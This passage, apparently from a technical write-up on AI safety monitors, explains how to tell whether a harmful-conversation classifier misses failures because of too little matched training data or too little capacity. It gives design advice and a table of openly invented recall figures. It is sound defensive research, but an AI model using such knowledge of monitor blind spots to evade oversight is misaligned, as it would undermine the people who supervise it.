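Matched training data added 18 to 21 points, while the larger classifier added 3 to 6. The two columns use somewhat different test examples, but an existing guard model scored 61.1 on one set and 62.3 on the other, so the sets were about equally difficult. The comparison covers the size of the classifier but not the size of the model the classifier reads.

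The two training sets should have the same number of examples, because otherwise the matched set might produce better results just by being larger. The test set also has to be large enough to measure the difference between monitors. With 200 harmful conversations and recall near 50%, the standard error of recall is about 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 benign conversations, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest scores. Training each monitor several times from different random starting points helps show which differences are real.

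The figures in the final table are invented. They show recall at a 1% false positive rate on one kind of failure.

| Small, original data | Large, original data | Small, matched data | Large, matched data | Likely cause of the small monitor's misses | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 85% | 87% | Data limit | Collect examples of this kind and keep the small monitor |
| 40% | 68% | 43% | 71% | Capacity limit | Use the larger monitor |
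| 40% | 42% | 55% | 85% | Both limits | Collect examples and use the larger monitor |
| 40% | 75% | 84% | 86% | Data limit, which the larger monitor mostly avoids | Choose whichever remedy costs less |
| 40% | 30% | 85% | 88% | Data limit, with a shortcut that grows with size | Add counterexamples or rebalance the data before increasing size |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 43% | Evidence limit, wrong labels, or too little capacity at both sizes | Check the labels, then show the monitor more context, then try a much larger one |

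In the third row, a developer who tried only a larger monitor would gain 2 points and might conclude that size doesn't help. Trying only new data would add 15 points. Making both changes would add 45, because the small monitor can't represent the rule in the new data.

For failures that nobody has seen, a developer can add a third training set that covers many known kinds of failure but leaves out the one in the test. Recall after training on this set shows how much of the ceiling broader data can reach without examples of the tested failure. Feng and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on MOOD at six model sizes.
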